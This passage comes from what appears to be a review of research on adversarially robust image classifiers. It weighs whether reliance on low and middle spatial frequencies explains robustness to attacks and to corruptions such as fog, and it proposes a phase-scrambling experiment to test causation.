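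To find an explanation, Machiraju and colleagues tested the networks on low-pass filtered images. The biologically inspired designs improved most when the filter began to let through middle frequencies, roughly 4 to 10 cycles on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 50 on ImageNet. They conclude that a mix of low and middle frequencies makes the designs robust to both attacks and corruptions. But they report this mix for all four designs, two of which do badly in fog, so the mix alone cannot explain CNNF's success. The feedback mechanism, which Machiraju and colleagues also suggest, is a better candidate because it can rebuild features that fog has obscured.

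The ImageNet range overlaps with the human channel, and Shao and colleagues found that imposing the human channel reduces robustness. These findings are compatible if middle-frequency use accompanies robustness in brain-like networks without causing it. The brain-like designs are also robust only to small attacks. They were comparable to or better than adversarially trained networks at 0.25/255 and 1/255, but worse at 4/255 and 8/255. They therefore do not show that a network can be as robust as an adversarially trained one at the usual budgets and still work well in fog.

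### Which claims survive

The evidence that robust networks rely more on low frequencies is good for small images and weaker for ImageNet. Relying on low frequencies does not make a network robust at the usual budget of 8/255, where networks trained on low-pass images and networks with a low-frequency Jacobian both have almost no accuracy left. At smaller budgets, Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest effect. There is little evidence that robustness requires giving up high frequencies, although no network in these studies combines strong robustness with an ordinary network's use of fine detail.

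Shao and colleagues' experiment is the most careful test of causation, but it used brain-guided networks rather than adversarially trained ones. Adversarial perturbations against brain-guided networks still have much of their energy at high frequencies, and the guidance shifts that energy only slightly. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produces a far larger shift, and it may create robustness in a different way. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would apply phase scrambling during adversarial training, so that the network could not benefit from low frequencies, and then measure how much robustness remained.
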